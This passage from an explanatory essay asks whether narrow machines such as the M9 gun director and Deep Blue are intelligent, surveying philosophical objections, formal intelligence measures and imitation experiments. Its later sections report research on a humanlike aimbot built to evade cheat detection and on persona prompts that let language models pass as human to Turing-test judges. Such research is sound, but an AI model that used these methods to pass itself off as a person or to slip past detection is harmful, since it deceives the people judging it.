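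Papert was more persuasive about the standard Dreyfus applied, which was a person who never misses anything. Dreyfus imagined a machine betting on horses. He argued that there is always another fact that might matter, such as whether the horse is allergic to goldenrod, so the machine has to leave some out and will sometimes do worse than an intelligent person. Papert pointed out that every human gambler also leaves facts out, and will sometimes do worse than another person or even a machine.

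Papert also objected to treating whether computers can play chess as a "yes or no" question. He argued that some computers could play to some degree, and that the useful question was how well. Dreyfus had written that no chess program could play even amateur chess. In 1967 Papert arranged for Dreyfus to play a program written by Richard Greenblatt at MIT, and Dreyfus lost.

Papert thought this left Dreyfus with two poor options. He could dismiss Greenblatt's program because it wasn't world champion and didn't think like a person, which meant demanding superhuman ability from machines, or he could admit he had been wrong about chess and then have to explain why anyone should trust the same method on other subjects. Thirty years later, a machine beat the world champion, and critics could no longer fault machines for playing poorly.

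### Deep Blue

In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, by 3½ games to 2½. It examined sequences of possible moves and replies, and scored the position at the end of each. It chose the move that led to the best score if Kasparov always made his strongest reply. Grandmasters had helped IBM's engineers decide which features, such as a well-protected king, should raise a position's score.

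Papert had taken 30 as a plausible average number of legal moves in a chess position. Looking ahead three moves by each side would mean examining 30<sup>6</sup> lines, or 729 million. Deep Blue could examine about 200 million positions a second, so that would take under four seconds. One more move by each side would multiply the work by 900 and take nearly an hour. The machine looked further ahead by abandoning bad moves early. If it had already found a move that kept the game level, and the first reply it examined to another move won Kasparov a rook for nothing, it could skip the remaining replies to that move.

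Many commentators said this was blind calculation, not intelligence. The computer scientist Drew McDermott replied in the New York Times that month that saying Deep Blue didn't really think about chess was like saying an aeroplane doesn't really fly because it doesn't flap its wings. He also argued that any science of intelligence would have to explain intelligent behaviour in terms of huge numbers of small steps that are not themselves intelligent. If so, finding such steps in Deep Blue doesn't show that it lacks intelligence, because we should expect to find them in Kasparov too.

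McDermott found it hard to credit Deep Blue with much intelligence, because breadth seemed to him the essence of intelligence and the machine could not pick up a chess piece or talk about the game it had just won. With his aeroplane analogy, he answered objections to how the machine worked, but not the objection that it could do only one thing.

John Searle, writing in the New York Review of Books in 1999, denied that Deep Blue was playing chess in any sense that mattered, and said Kasparov's real opponents were the engineers and programmers. The machine manipulated symbols that its programmers used to represent pieces and moves, but the symbols could equally have represented dance steps, because they had no meaning to the machine. Searle adapted his Chinese room argument to chess, imagining a man who wins games by looking up symbols in a book without knowing that he is playing.

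This last point has some merit, because some of the machine's chess knowledge came from people. But none of those people could have beaten Kasparov, so whatever made the difference was in the machine they built. Searle's main argument, like his original Chinese room argument, applies to every program, so someone who thinks Deep Blue lacked intelligence because it could do only one thing needs a different argument.

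The M9 is a harder case for Searle than Deep Blue in one respect. An IBM employee moved the pieces for Deep Blue, whereas the M9's voltages came from telescopes following a real aircraft and controlled a real gun, so it is harder to argue that they could just as well have stood for dance steps. Searle had rejected a similar reply to the Chinese room, arguing that sensor readings only give the machine more symbols. Even if he was wrong about that, the connection to a real aircraft makes the M9's signals about something without making the machine intelligent.

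Campaigne dismissed the idea of a machine as chess champion 33 years before Deep Blue won. "Bicycles are not used in the Olympic footraces", he said, and if they were, a cyclist would be world champion. He added that a rule against mechanical aids in chess would be a clue that researchers were getting somewhere. Chess federations now ban players from consulting computers during games. Campaigne's bicycle analogy and McDermott's aeroplane analogy lead to opposite conclusions. A footrace tests running, not just reaching the finish, while anything that stays in the air under its own control is flying. The question is whether playing chess well is more like winning a footrace or flying.

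### The AI effect

In his 1952 radio broadcast, Turing said that once people can see cause and effect at work in the brain, they stop regarding the process as thinking and call it a kind of unimaginative donkey-work. He said that one might therefore be tempted to define thinking as the mental processes we do not understand.

J. Meszar went further in Bell Laboratories' magazine in 1953, writing that a mental process "is not thinking" if automatic systems can adequately reproduce it (quoted by Campaigne). Turing's remark is about understanding a process and Meszar's is about reproducing it, so they disagree about a machine that works although nobody can explain how. Meszar's rule also implies that no machine can think, so it is useless for deciding whether a particular machine does.

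Meszar's rule is an extreme form of the AI effect. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* gives the example of chess, which people had used as a proxy for thinking but which suddenly became less important in discussions of intelligence after Deep Blue won. The article also reports cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's view that people downgrade such tasks to mere mechanical abilities to keep humanity special.

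Raising the standard for intelligence after a machine meets it could be unfair, because if people raise it only for that reason, no machine will ever satisfy them. But they might also have learnt something. When a machine without general ability does a task well, it shows that the task doesn't require general ability, and people who thought it did should change their minds. Both explanations predict that chess would lose its status as a sign of intelligence after 1997, so we can't tell from that loss which is right.

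One way to tell them apart is to look at what people predicted beforehand. In 1979 Hofstadter predicted that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have general intelligence and could do more than play chess. Deep Blue proved him wrong, because it could do nothing else. He had begun to change his mind in 1996, when an earlier version won one game against Kasparov. He said he used to think chess required thought and now realised it didn't, because a player could bypass deep thinking just as one can fly without flapping one's wings.

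McDermott used the same comparison a year later to defend Deep Blue. He likened thinking to flying, which an aeroplane really does, whereas Hofstadter likened it to flapping, which an aeroplane doesn't need. The comparison therefore can't settle whether Deep Blue was thinking. Hofstadter still had a good reason to revise his view of chess, because his prediction had turned out to be false.

A second check is to change the task slightly. If someone had altered how the knight moves, Kasparov could have played a decent game within minutes. Deep Blue's engineers had built the rules of chess into its chips, so they would have had to redesign the chips. This suggests that Kasparov's skill, unlike Deep Blue's, drew on abilities that were useful for other tasks.

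The same difference explains why playing chess well might be evidence of intelligence in a person but not in a machine. Kasparov couldn't examine 200 million positions a second like Deep Blue, so he had to play well in some other way. Where they used the same method, though, it would be unfair to give only Kasparov credit for it. Both used memorised openings, and if those don't show intelligence in Deep Blue, they don't show it in Kasparov either.

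It also matters when people raised their objections. Campaigne said that people must agree in advance on what would adequately demonstrate intelligence, though he had no hope that they would. Scientific American complains that GPT-4.5's success in the Turing test barely made the news in 2025. But Searle and Block had argued in 1980 and 1981 that passing the test wouldn't be enough to show intelligence, so people who agreed with them then are not changing their standard now. Someone who accepted the test until a machine passed it needs to explain the change.

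The accusation is much weaker when the task is aiming a gun. Cats aim ahead of running mice, and few people ever considered leading a moving target one of the mind's higher achievements. So most people who deny that the M9 was intelligent are not dropping a standard it had met, and anyone who thinks it was intelligent has to argue from what the machine did.

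## What formal measures of intelligence say about a narrow machine

A formal measure of intelligence is a rule that turns what a machine does into a score or grade. Most such rules don't require conversation, so researchers can apply them to a gun director like the M9, which could never take part in Turing's game. The M9 scores almost nothing on some of these measures and gets the top performance grade on another, because their designers chose to give credit for different things.

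### Legg and Hutter's formula

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, a definition they distilled from many informal ones by psychologists and AI researchers. In their mathematical version, an agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment responds to each action with an observation and a reward. The goal is to collect as much reward as possible. Legg and Hutter point out that control engineers use the same arrangement under other names, so it suits a gun director well. The M9's actions are two angles and a fuse setting, and its observations are the readings from the telescopes and the range instrument. The reward could be 1 if the shell bursts within 37 m of the aircraft and 0 if it doesn't.

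The score of an agent π, written Υ(π), is

Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> × V(π, μ)

Here μ stands for an environment, and V(π, μ) is the total reward agent π can expect to earn in it, which is at most 1. If a gun director gets one shot and has a 30% chance of a hit, V is 0.3. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that describes the environment. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K because a very short program can print it, whereas a long random string usually needs a program about as long as itself. Each environment has a weight of 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup>, which halves with every extra bit. The Σ adds up weight times expected reward for every environment a computer could simulate.

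There are infinitely many such environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to the simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A complicated polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58, but intelligence tests mark 10 as correct. Weighting simple environments heavily favours agents that expect simple patterns.

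The weight depends on the environment's complexity, which is different from its difficulty. An environment might contain a huge amount of detail and still give the full reward whatever the agent does.

### A worked example

Suppose there are only five environments, with complexity K from 1 to 5, although the real sum has infinitely many terms. A generalist earns half the possible reward in every environment. A specialist earns the full reward in the most complex environment, which we can call aiming, and nothing in the others.

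| K | Weight | Generalist's reward | Specialist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 5 (aiming) | 0.03125 | 0.5 | 1 |
| **Score** | | **0.484** | **0.031** |

The generalist scores about fifteen times as much, although the specialist is twice as good at aiming.

But the length of a description depends on the language we write it in. Suppose we switch to a programming language with a built-in command for aiming problems, so that aiming now has K = 1 and the environment that used to be simplest has K = 5. The generalist still scores 0.484, because it earns the same reward in every environment. Although neither machine has changed, the specialist now scores 0.5, which is higher than the generalist's score.

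A narrow machine has some intelligence on this measure, and its rank depends on the weight given to each environment. Having some intelligence means little here, because some environments give reward whatever the agent does. Every agent therefore scores above zero, including one that does nothing.

Legg and Hutter say Deep Blue would score very low because it can only play chess. They rank it below a very simple program that records which actions have led to reward and usually repeats the best one. They don't discuss gun directors, but the M9 would probably fare no better than Deep Blue. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) notes that environments with a K of 100 or less determine almost the whole score. A hundred bits is about a dozen characters of text, and describing the wind, the air density and the drift of a spinning shell would take far more than that in any ordinary programming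 language. Perfect aim in that environment would therefore add less than 10<sup>−30</sup> to the M9's score. Its arithmetic would also work in some simpler environments, such as one where a dot moves steadily along a line, but it would fail in far more.

Nobody can calculate the exact score of the M9 or anything else, because no program can find the shortest description of every environment. Legg and Hutter accept this and compare intelligence to randomness, which mathematicians can define exactly although no set of tests can prove that a sequence is random. They also admit that they don't know how well a person would score. Much of the human brain is specialised for handling information from the senses, and they think some learning programs might score about as well as people. It is therefore plausible, but not proven, that people would score higher than gun directors.

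The machine's score does not depend on how it works. Legg and Hutter respond to Block's enormous table of stored replies by saying that if it really did succeed in a wide range of environments, they wouldn't care how. By the same reasoning, the M9 scores badly because it can do so little, not because it is a mere mechanism.

### Choosing the description language

Legg and Hutter point out that changing the language can change K by no more than a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates one language into the other. But each bit added to K halves the weight, and each bit removed doubles it. In the worked example, switching languages lowered K by four bits, which multiplied the weight of aiming by 16.

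Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, later showed how bad this problem can get. They proved that for any fixed way of behaving that a computer could carry out, some description language gives it very nearly the highest possible score. For example, an environment could treat an agent normally as long as it does exactly what the M9 would do, and give it no further reward once it does anything else. A language can make this environment so simple to describe that it has most of the total weight. Any agent that departs from the M9's behaviour then loses nearly everything, and the M9 scores close to the top. The same method can give a near-top score to an agent that does nothing. Leike and Hutter conclude that the score is "entirely subjective".

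They also say that such languages are unnatural. That would be a good answer if someone could say which languages are natural, but they report that the best-known attempt failed.

In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) tested several learning agents in environments generated as random programs in a very simple programming language. The agents they expected to be more intelligent scored higher, and small changes to the language made little difference. They acknowledge that they tried only one basic language, but it was the first they picked, which suggests that sensible results don't require a carefully chosen one. Their result makes it less likely that an ordinary language would rank a gun director near the top, though it can't show that the weights are correct.

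Some critics reject the weights altogether. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but finds no justification for using Occam's razor to weight the environments.

*AI Evaluation* (Hernández-Orallo, 2016) lists three common ways to combine a machine's results: taking the average, the worst or the best. In the worked example, the generalist wins 0.5 to 0 on worst results, and the specialist wins 1 to 0.5 on best results. People who call a machine intelligent because it does one thing brilliantly are in effect judging it only by its best result.

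### Credit for learning or for performance

In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, rather than by skill itself. His measure takes into account what the system's makers built in, how much practice it had, and how far the new tasks differ from those it had met before. By this measure, a machine that becomes good at chess after ten games is more intelligent than one that needs ten million, even if they end up playing equally well.

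The M9 acquires no skills, so it scores almost nothing. Its designers worked out how to aim and built the method into its circuits. It does adjust its estimates to each new aircraft, so it can follow a flight nobody has recorded before. *Human ≠ AGI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) quotes Chollet's distinction between local generalisation, which means coping with expected variation within one task, and broad generalisation, which means coping with surprises across many related tasks. The M9 is capable only of local generalisation, since it could not switch to a related task such as landing the aircraft.

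By Chollet's measure, a worse gun director could be more intelligent than a better one. Wiener wanted his predictor to learn the habits of a particular flight, but it failed to beat a simple rule on real aircraft. If a machine of that kind learned anything useful from a few seconds of flight, it would still count as more intelligent than the M9, which brought aircraft down. That seems right if intelligence is what lets a system deal with things its makers didn't foresee, but the measure would be a poor way to choose a gun director.

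Meredith Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind took the opposite approach in their "Levels of AGI" (artificial general intelligence). They grade a system on how well it performs and how wide a range of tasks it covers. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) explains that a competent system outperforms more than 50% of people, an expert system 90%, a virtuoso system 99% and a superhuman system everyone. The table in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), which is based on the DeepMind table, lists Stockfish, a chess program, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as examples of "Superhuman Narrow AI".

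The M9 seems to belong in that category too, at least for the aiming calculation. But researchers sometimes grade the same system differently. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* rates AlphaGo, a program that beat leading professional Go players, as superhuman, while *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) rates it one grade lower, as virtuoso.

The scheme's Level 0, for things that aren't AI, raises a more serious difficulty. A pocket calculator outperforms everyone at long division, so performance alone can't separate Level 0 from Level 5. The M9 belongs at Level 0 or Level 5 depending on whether we have already decided that it counts as AI. The levels are useful for describing a machine only after we have made that decision.

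Hernández-Orallo argues that testing a specialised system on its task measures its performance, not its intelligence. He thinks specialised machines need this kind of test, while general ones need tests of what they can learn. On his view, the M9's top grade is valid, but only as a measure of how well it aims.

### Whether a single scale is possible

Chollet and Morris disagree about what to count, while the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel think there is no correct way to combine the results into one score. Their paper *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) defines intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. The M9 has a little of this capacity, since it uses telescope readings to put a shell near an aircraft. But the number of possible goals and environments is immense, so anyone who wants a single score has to divide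 them into types, decide how much each type matters and combine the results. They argue that a machine that scores 3.56 under one model will score very differently under another that is about equally plausible.

In 1960, Paul Armer described intelligence as a continuum with many dimensions. Chilson and Schwitzgebel add a reason to distrust any attempt to reduce these dimensions to one. People usually choose the tasks used to measure intelligence, and they choose tasks people are good at. We don't consider ourselves less intelligent because we can't communicate with dolphins by echolocation or dodge softballs while hovering in the air.

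*Learning, Social Intelligence and the Turing Test* (Edmonds and Gershenson, 2012) had reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. It describes intelligence as relative to goals and environment and "not an ordinal quality", meaning that we can't rank things by it. It relies on the "no free lunch" theorems, which prove that no learning method beats any other when we average over every possible problem. This support is weaker than it looks because, as Hernández-Orallo explains, the theorems apply only under special assumptions, such as that every problem is equally likely, including problems with no pattern at all. The real world doesn't meet these assumptions. For example, the M9 worked because aircraft mostly keep flying in roughly the same direction.

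The best way to defend a scale is to admit that its weights are partly arbitrary and show that many comparisons don't depend on the exact weights. The decathlon's scoring tables are arbitrary too, but no sensible table would give the gold medal to a champion shot-putter who can't run or jump. In the worked example, the specialist beats the generalist only if aiming has more than half of the total weight. Even if the generalist scored 0 at aiming and 0.5 at everything else, the specialist would win only if aiming had more than a third of the weight. If a ten-year-old child is at least that good at most other things, we can safely say that the child is more intelligent than the M9 without knowing the right weights.

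Chilson and Schwitzgebel could correctly answer that this depends on how we count tasks. Aiming at aircraft, ships, lorries and geese could be one task or four, and someone who divided aiming finely enough could fill a third of the list with it. But we could divide conversation, cooking and climbing stairs just as finely, so the M9 would come out ahead of the child only if someone divided aiming finely and left nearly everything else whole. Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves concede much of this point when they say that chess machines are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness".

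This defence fails when both machines are narrow. If the M9 can only aim and Deep Blue can only play chess, the machine whose task has more weight scores higher, and there is no obvious reason to give either task more weight. So we can use a scale to show that the M9 is less intelligent than a child, but probably not to show whether it is less intelligent than Deep Blue.

Another defence is that abilities tend to go together. People who do well on one kind of intelligence test usually do well on others, so different weightings rank them in much the same order. Something similar may be true of language models, since researchers have found that many of their abilities rise with the amount of computing used to train them. But this defence doesn't work for the M9, which is excellent at one task and useless at all others.

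### Definitions from 2025 and 2026

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It scores systems in ten areas, including general knowledge, reasoning, memory and speed, drawn from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a leading theory of human mental abilities. Each area is worth 10%, and a system that scores 100% is an AGI. GPT-4, a language model from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%.

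The M9 would score 0%, because it couldn't take the tests. A generous examiner might build special versions of two of them, one for reaction time and one for the speed and accuracy of moving a pointer. Each is worth 1%, so a modern targeting machine might get 2%.

One reason the score is so low is that Hendrycks and colleagues left out physical abilities such as motor skills, to measure the mind rather than the quality of its sensors or moving parts. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) lists 16 broad abilities in the underlying theory, including psychomotor ability and psychomotor speed. If all 16 counted equally, a machine with perfect scores on only those two would get 12.5%, still far below GPT-4's score on ten abilities. The exclusion is also a little unfair to a gun director, because the M9's achievement was to calculate where an aircraft would be, which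 doesn't depend on how the gun then moves.

Weighting every ability equally is another choice. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a system could score 90% on speed and 0% on storing new memories, and still get 9 points for speed. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weightings could be reasonable and that a total can hide a crippling weakness, so they recommend also publishing the full profile of scores. This brings them closer to Chilson and Schwitzgebel's position.

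*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) treats general intelligence as sufficient ability in every area. It combines the scores in several ways, some of which give weak areas more weight than an ordinary average does. One way is to multiply the ten scores together and take the tenth root, which makes the total zero if any score is zero. The M9 would score zero in at least nine areas, so its total would be zero.

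In 2007, Legg and Hutter raised a different worry about giving human tests to machines. People who design tests for humans assume that the test-taker isn't just a collection of special-purpose programs, one for each type of question. A computer might be exactly that, and could score respectably while being nearly useless at anything else. If so, enough narrow machines combined could look like a general intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues partly address this worry. Their tests include learning new information and working out unstated rules, and they advise examiners to reword questions in case a system has trained on them. A collection of fixed machines like the M9 would fail the learning tests however many it contained.

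Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the prominent AI researcher Yann LeCun, seem at first to favor narrow machines in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They argue that human intelligence isn't general either, since people are good at what helped their ancestors survive and bad at much else. Even Magnus Carlsen, often called the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, because an ordinary computer can beat him. They think AI researchers should build superb specialists instead of aiming for generality, because a system built to do everything will probably be worse at each task than one built for that task.

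Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, objected that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He argued that a brain could in principle learn anything a computer can calculate, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues replied that people always have limited time and memory, and so can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Both claims can be true, because Hassabis is describing what a brain could do without limits and LeCun what it can do within them. Neither description fits the M9, which couldn't learn to play noughts and crosses however much time it had.

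Goldfeder and colleagues praise specialists, but the M9 would get no credit under their proposal, which measures intelligence by how fast a system learns new tasks. Their goal is a system that can learn to beat people at anything useful, and such a system might produce a specialist like the M9. In 1943 the engineers at Bell Laboratories were the ones who could adapt, having moved from telephones to anti-aircraft guns.

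| Measure | What earns credit | Verdict on the M9 |
|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | Reward in all environments, mostly simple ones | Above zero, but very low in any ordinary description language |
| Chollet | Learning new skills efficiently | Almost nothing |
| Levels of AGI | Outperforming people, on few tasks or many | Superhuman at the calculation, if it counts as AI |
| Chilson and Schwitzgebel | Using information to achieve goals | A little intelligence, very narrow, with no overall score |
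| Hendrycks and colleagues | Matching an educated adult in ten areas | 0%, or about 2% from a generous examiner |
| Goldfeder and colleagues | Learning useful tasks quickly | Nothing |

None of these measures has a cut-off below which a machine isn't intelligent at all. Hendrycks and colleagues set 100% as the threshold for AGI, and a dog would score far below that, though most people would say that a dog has some intelligence. Two people could therefore agree on every score in the table but disagree about whether a very low score means the M9 was slightly intelligent or not intelligent at all.

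## Imitation experiments in conversation and in shooting games

In 2008 Philip Hingston, an Australian computer scientist, ran a version of Turing's test called BotPrize in Unreal Tournament 2004, a video game in which players run around a virtual world and shoot one another. Programs called bots can also play. Like a gun director, a bot has to locate a moving target and aim a weapon at it. Hingston wanted to know whether judges could tell from the play alone which opponents were bots.

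### BotPrize

*A Turing Test for Computer Game Bots* (Hingston, 2009) describes ten-minute matches in which a judge, a human player and a bot all fought each other. Five judges each met five human players and five bots over five rounds. Hingston switched off the game's chat, gave every character the same appearance and assigned random names, so that judges could identify a bot only by how it played. The human players were students competing for a small cash prize, and they tried to win rather than help the judge.

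After each match, the judge rated both opponents on a five-step scale, with "This player is human" at the top. To pass, a bot needed the top rating from four of the five judges, and no bot achieved this. Hingston set the threshold as high as 80% because judges could call both opponents human, so a person could in principle score 100%.

Hingston would not have called a bot intelligent for passing, because he thought intelligence was only one possible way of appearing human. He also counted superhuman play as a defect, since it frustrates opponents and doesn't look human. He cites an earlier experiment by Laird and Duchi, whose judges watched recordings of people and bots playing another shooting game, Quake. Decision time and aiming skill strongly affected whether a bot seemed human, while aggression and the number of tactics did not. The results varied so much that they were only suggestive.

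In later contests, each player carried a "judging gun" alongside ordinary weapons and used it during the game to tag opponents as human or bot. In 2012 two bots reached a humanness rating of 52%, above the 50% they needed to win, while human players averaged 40%, according to UT Austin News' *Artificially Intelligent Game Bots Pass the Turing Test on Turing’s Centenary*. The winners were UT^2, from the University of Texas at Austin, and MirrorBot, by the Romanian computer scientist Mihai Polceanu. New Atlas puts the average for the four human players at 41.4% and the best human score at 53.3%.

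Gizmodo fairly objected that real people should have scored 100% and that the judges had failed to recognise them. New Atlas puts the bots' average at 34.2%, so the judges called people human only about seven percentage points more often than they called bots human. No person would have met Hingston's 80% standard in 2012 either, although the comparison is rough because the 2012 judges were deciding in the middle of a fight. The result shows that these judges could not pick out the two winning bots, but it is poor evidence that the bots played in a more human way than the people did.

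### Worse aim, better score

*UTˆ2*, by Schrum, Karpov and Miikkulainen, reports that the bot UT^2 had a humanness rating of only 27.3% in 2010. The team produced the bot's fighting behaviour by neuroevolution, which imitates natural selection. The computer creates many small neural networks, lets each one control a bot, keeps those that fight best, makes slightly altered copies of them and repeats the process.

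Jacob Schrum told UT Austin News that if eliminating enemies is the only goal, a bot evolves towards perfect aim, "which is not very human-like". The team therefore made the bot less accurate when it moved quickly or its target was far away, and let evolution find the best way to fight within those limits. Risto Miikkulainen, who led the team, told UT Austin that the networks that fought well also behaved much like people, so the team didn't need to reward humanlike behaviour separately. But the limits on accuracy had already ruled out perfect aim, the least human way of winning.

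To move around and get unstuck, UT^2 searched a database of recorded human play for a similar situation and did what the person had done. People also hold grudges, chasing a particular opponent even when it isn't in their interests, so the team programmed UT^2 to do the same. Polceanu's *MirrorBot* describes a bot that instead mirrored its opponents' behaviour. A bot that copies its opponent gets some of its humanness from that opponent, so its score may be a poor measure of what it could do alone.

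Świechowski and Ślęzak (2025), in *The Many Challenges of Human-Like Agents in Virtual Game Environments*, note that pixel-perfect aim and unlimited reaction speed mark a player as a bot. But removing that precision often leaves the bot too weak to look like a competent person. Better aim therefore helps a machine in this kind of test until it reaches a good human level and then counts against it, whereas for an army choosing a gun director, more accuracy is always better.

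### Aimbots that move like people

People who cheat in shooting games have the same problem as the Texas team. An aimbot is a program that moves the player's mouse towards an enemy, and if the movement looks mechanical, other players or the game's owners may notice. In *GAN-Aimbots*, Kanervisto, Kinnunen and Hautamäki (2022) describe an aimbot that learned to move the mouse as people do, which they tested in the 1993 game Doom. The player still moved around and fired, and the aimbot only helped with aiming.

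They compared it with two simpler aimbots. The "strong" one moved the player's aim 60% of the remaining distance to the target in each frame, with some random wobble. If an enemy was 10 degrees from the player's aim, the gap would shrink to about 4 degrees, then 1.6, then 0.64. Doom ran at 35 frames a second, so these three steps took less than a tenth of a second. The "light" aimbot covered 40% of the remaining distance per frame and switched on only when an enemy was within 5 degrees, compared with 15 for the strong one.

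The humanlike aimbot used two neural networks. The first received the player's last 20 frames of mouse movement and the position of a target, and generated the next five movements. The second received either those movements or real ones recorded from a person, and classified them as generated or real. Training made the second network better at detecting generated movements, and the first better at producing movements that passed as real and ended near the target. This is an imitation game with a machine as the judge. After training on 20 minutes of human play, the aimbot moved in small steps and sometimes overshot its target and missed.

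To see whether people could detect the cheating, Kanervisto and colleagues recorded five players with and without each aimbot and cut the recordings into 60 clips of 30 seconds. Three judges experienced in studying such footage and three people who regularly play shooting games graded each clip as not suspicious, suspicious or definitely cheating. The accuracy figures came from a separate group of 22 players.

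| Aimbot | Shots that hit | Kills per game | Experienced judges: "definitely cheating" | Regular players: "definitely cheating" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.1% | 12.1 | 4.4% | 0% |
| Light | 42.3% | 15.7 | 33.3% | 71.1% |
| Strong | 56.1% | 22.0 | 51.1% | 100% |
| Humanlike | 42.7% | 15.5 | 11.1% | 6.7% |

The humanlike aimbot improved players' accuracy as much as the light one, but regular players were about a tenth as likely to be sure that someone was cheating. They found nothing suspicious in only 62% of its clips, compared with 89% of clips of honest play. Experienced judges were more cautious about accusing anyone, because they knew that some honest players seem inhumanly skilled.

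Kanervisto and colleagues overstate their result when they call their aimbot undetectable, because they built an automatic detector that could catch it under some conditions. The detector examined mouse movements around each shot. When it had not been trained on this type of aimbot, it was wrong about 40% of the time, not much better than guessing. When they trained it on the exact aimbot and averaged its results over many shots, its error rate fell close to zero. Świechowski and Ślęzak likewise trained a program to separate people from bots in a tactical war game, and it scored 0.92 on a measure where 1 is perfect. Whether a machine can be told apart from a person may therefore depend on the judge's training and how much evidence the judge has.

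### Two-minute conversations

The largest test in conversation was "Human or Not?", an online game that attracted more than 1.5 million players in its first month in 2023. Each player chatted for two minutes with one partner and then guessed whether it was a person or a language model. Jannai, Meron and colleagues (2023) report in *Human or Not?* that messages were limited to 100 characters and that most chats contained only four or five messages from each side.

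Players guessed correctly 68% of the time overall. They judged real people to be human in 73% of cases and bots to be human in 40%, so they could tell the difference to some extent.

To hide the bots, the designers gave each one a name, a job and a personality, supplied some with local news and weather, and delayed replies to imitate typing. Some bots made deliberate spelling mistakes, and some left the chat if a player offended them. In about 26,000 chats where somebody commented on spelling, players identified the bots only 54.7% of the time. Jannai and colleagues suspect that players saw a mistake and assumed a person had made it.

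Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, objected that players saw only one partner and so couldn't compare the bot with a person. Nobody told them to behave as themselves either, and some pretended to be bots for fun, which makes people harder to recognise. Turing's game avoids the first problem because the judge questions a person and a machine together.

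### The three-party test

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists in San Diego, used that arrangement in an experiment they first released in 2025 and reported in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026). They recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website for paid research participants. A judge exchanged messages with a person and a machine on a split screen for up to five minutes, then chose which was the person. If judges can't tell them apart, they should pick the machine about half the time.

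Each participant played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the person being questioned. The researchers analysed 1,023 games, which had a median length of eight messages. They tested three language models and ELIZA, a program from the 1960s that follows simple written rules. Some models received only a minimal prompt, which gave some background information and told them that they were in a Turing test and should convince the judge they were human. Others also received the persona of an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang.

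| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, minimal prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, minimal prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, minimal prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Both models with the persona passed. The judges usually identified ELIZA as a machine, so at least most of them were paying attention. This matters because a machine could also win half its games against inattentive judges.

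GPT-4.5's 73% raises the same puzzle as BotPrize, since in both cases a machine seemed more human than the people it competed against. Rahimov and colleagues argue that a score above 50% shows the experiment was flawed. Jones and Bergen answer that judges compare each player with their own idea of a person, which a machine can match better than many real people do. They suggest that people might have done as well if they had also been told to play an introverted 19-year-old. Their answer seems right, because the test doesn't measure humanness directly, so real people won't necessarily get the best score.

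### The persona prompt

The persona prompt raised GPT-4.5's win rate from 36% to 73% without any change to the model. Jones and Bergen argue that this doesn't undermine the pass, because every program needs instructions and people wrote ELIZA's rules too. This is a good defence of the claim that a machine passed, but it means that a pass rate measures a model and its prompt together. The researchers had chosen this prompt after testing five prompts with seven models.

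They also concede that the models could not easily work out on their own how to seem human. A newer model, ChatGPT 5.2, could do this, at least when asked. For *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) described a planned Turing test to it and asked it to write the prompt. It wrote instructions to use incomplete sentences, forget details and avoid lists, with the aim "not to appear intelligent or helpful" but to be believable as an ordinary person. The researchers added only that each answer should be about as long as the human player's.

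Researchers ran the test in Finnish, expecting judges to do better than chance because models have had less Finnish text to learn from. In 36 games, 17 final verdicts were correct, 16 were wrong and 3 judges were undecided. Many judges took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a person, but they were right in only 2 of the 23 exchanges where they cited it. This supports Jones and Bergen's explanation of how a machine can beat real people, since the model matched what judges thought only a person would write.

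### Longer tests and better judges

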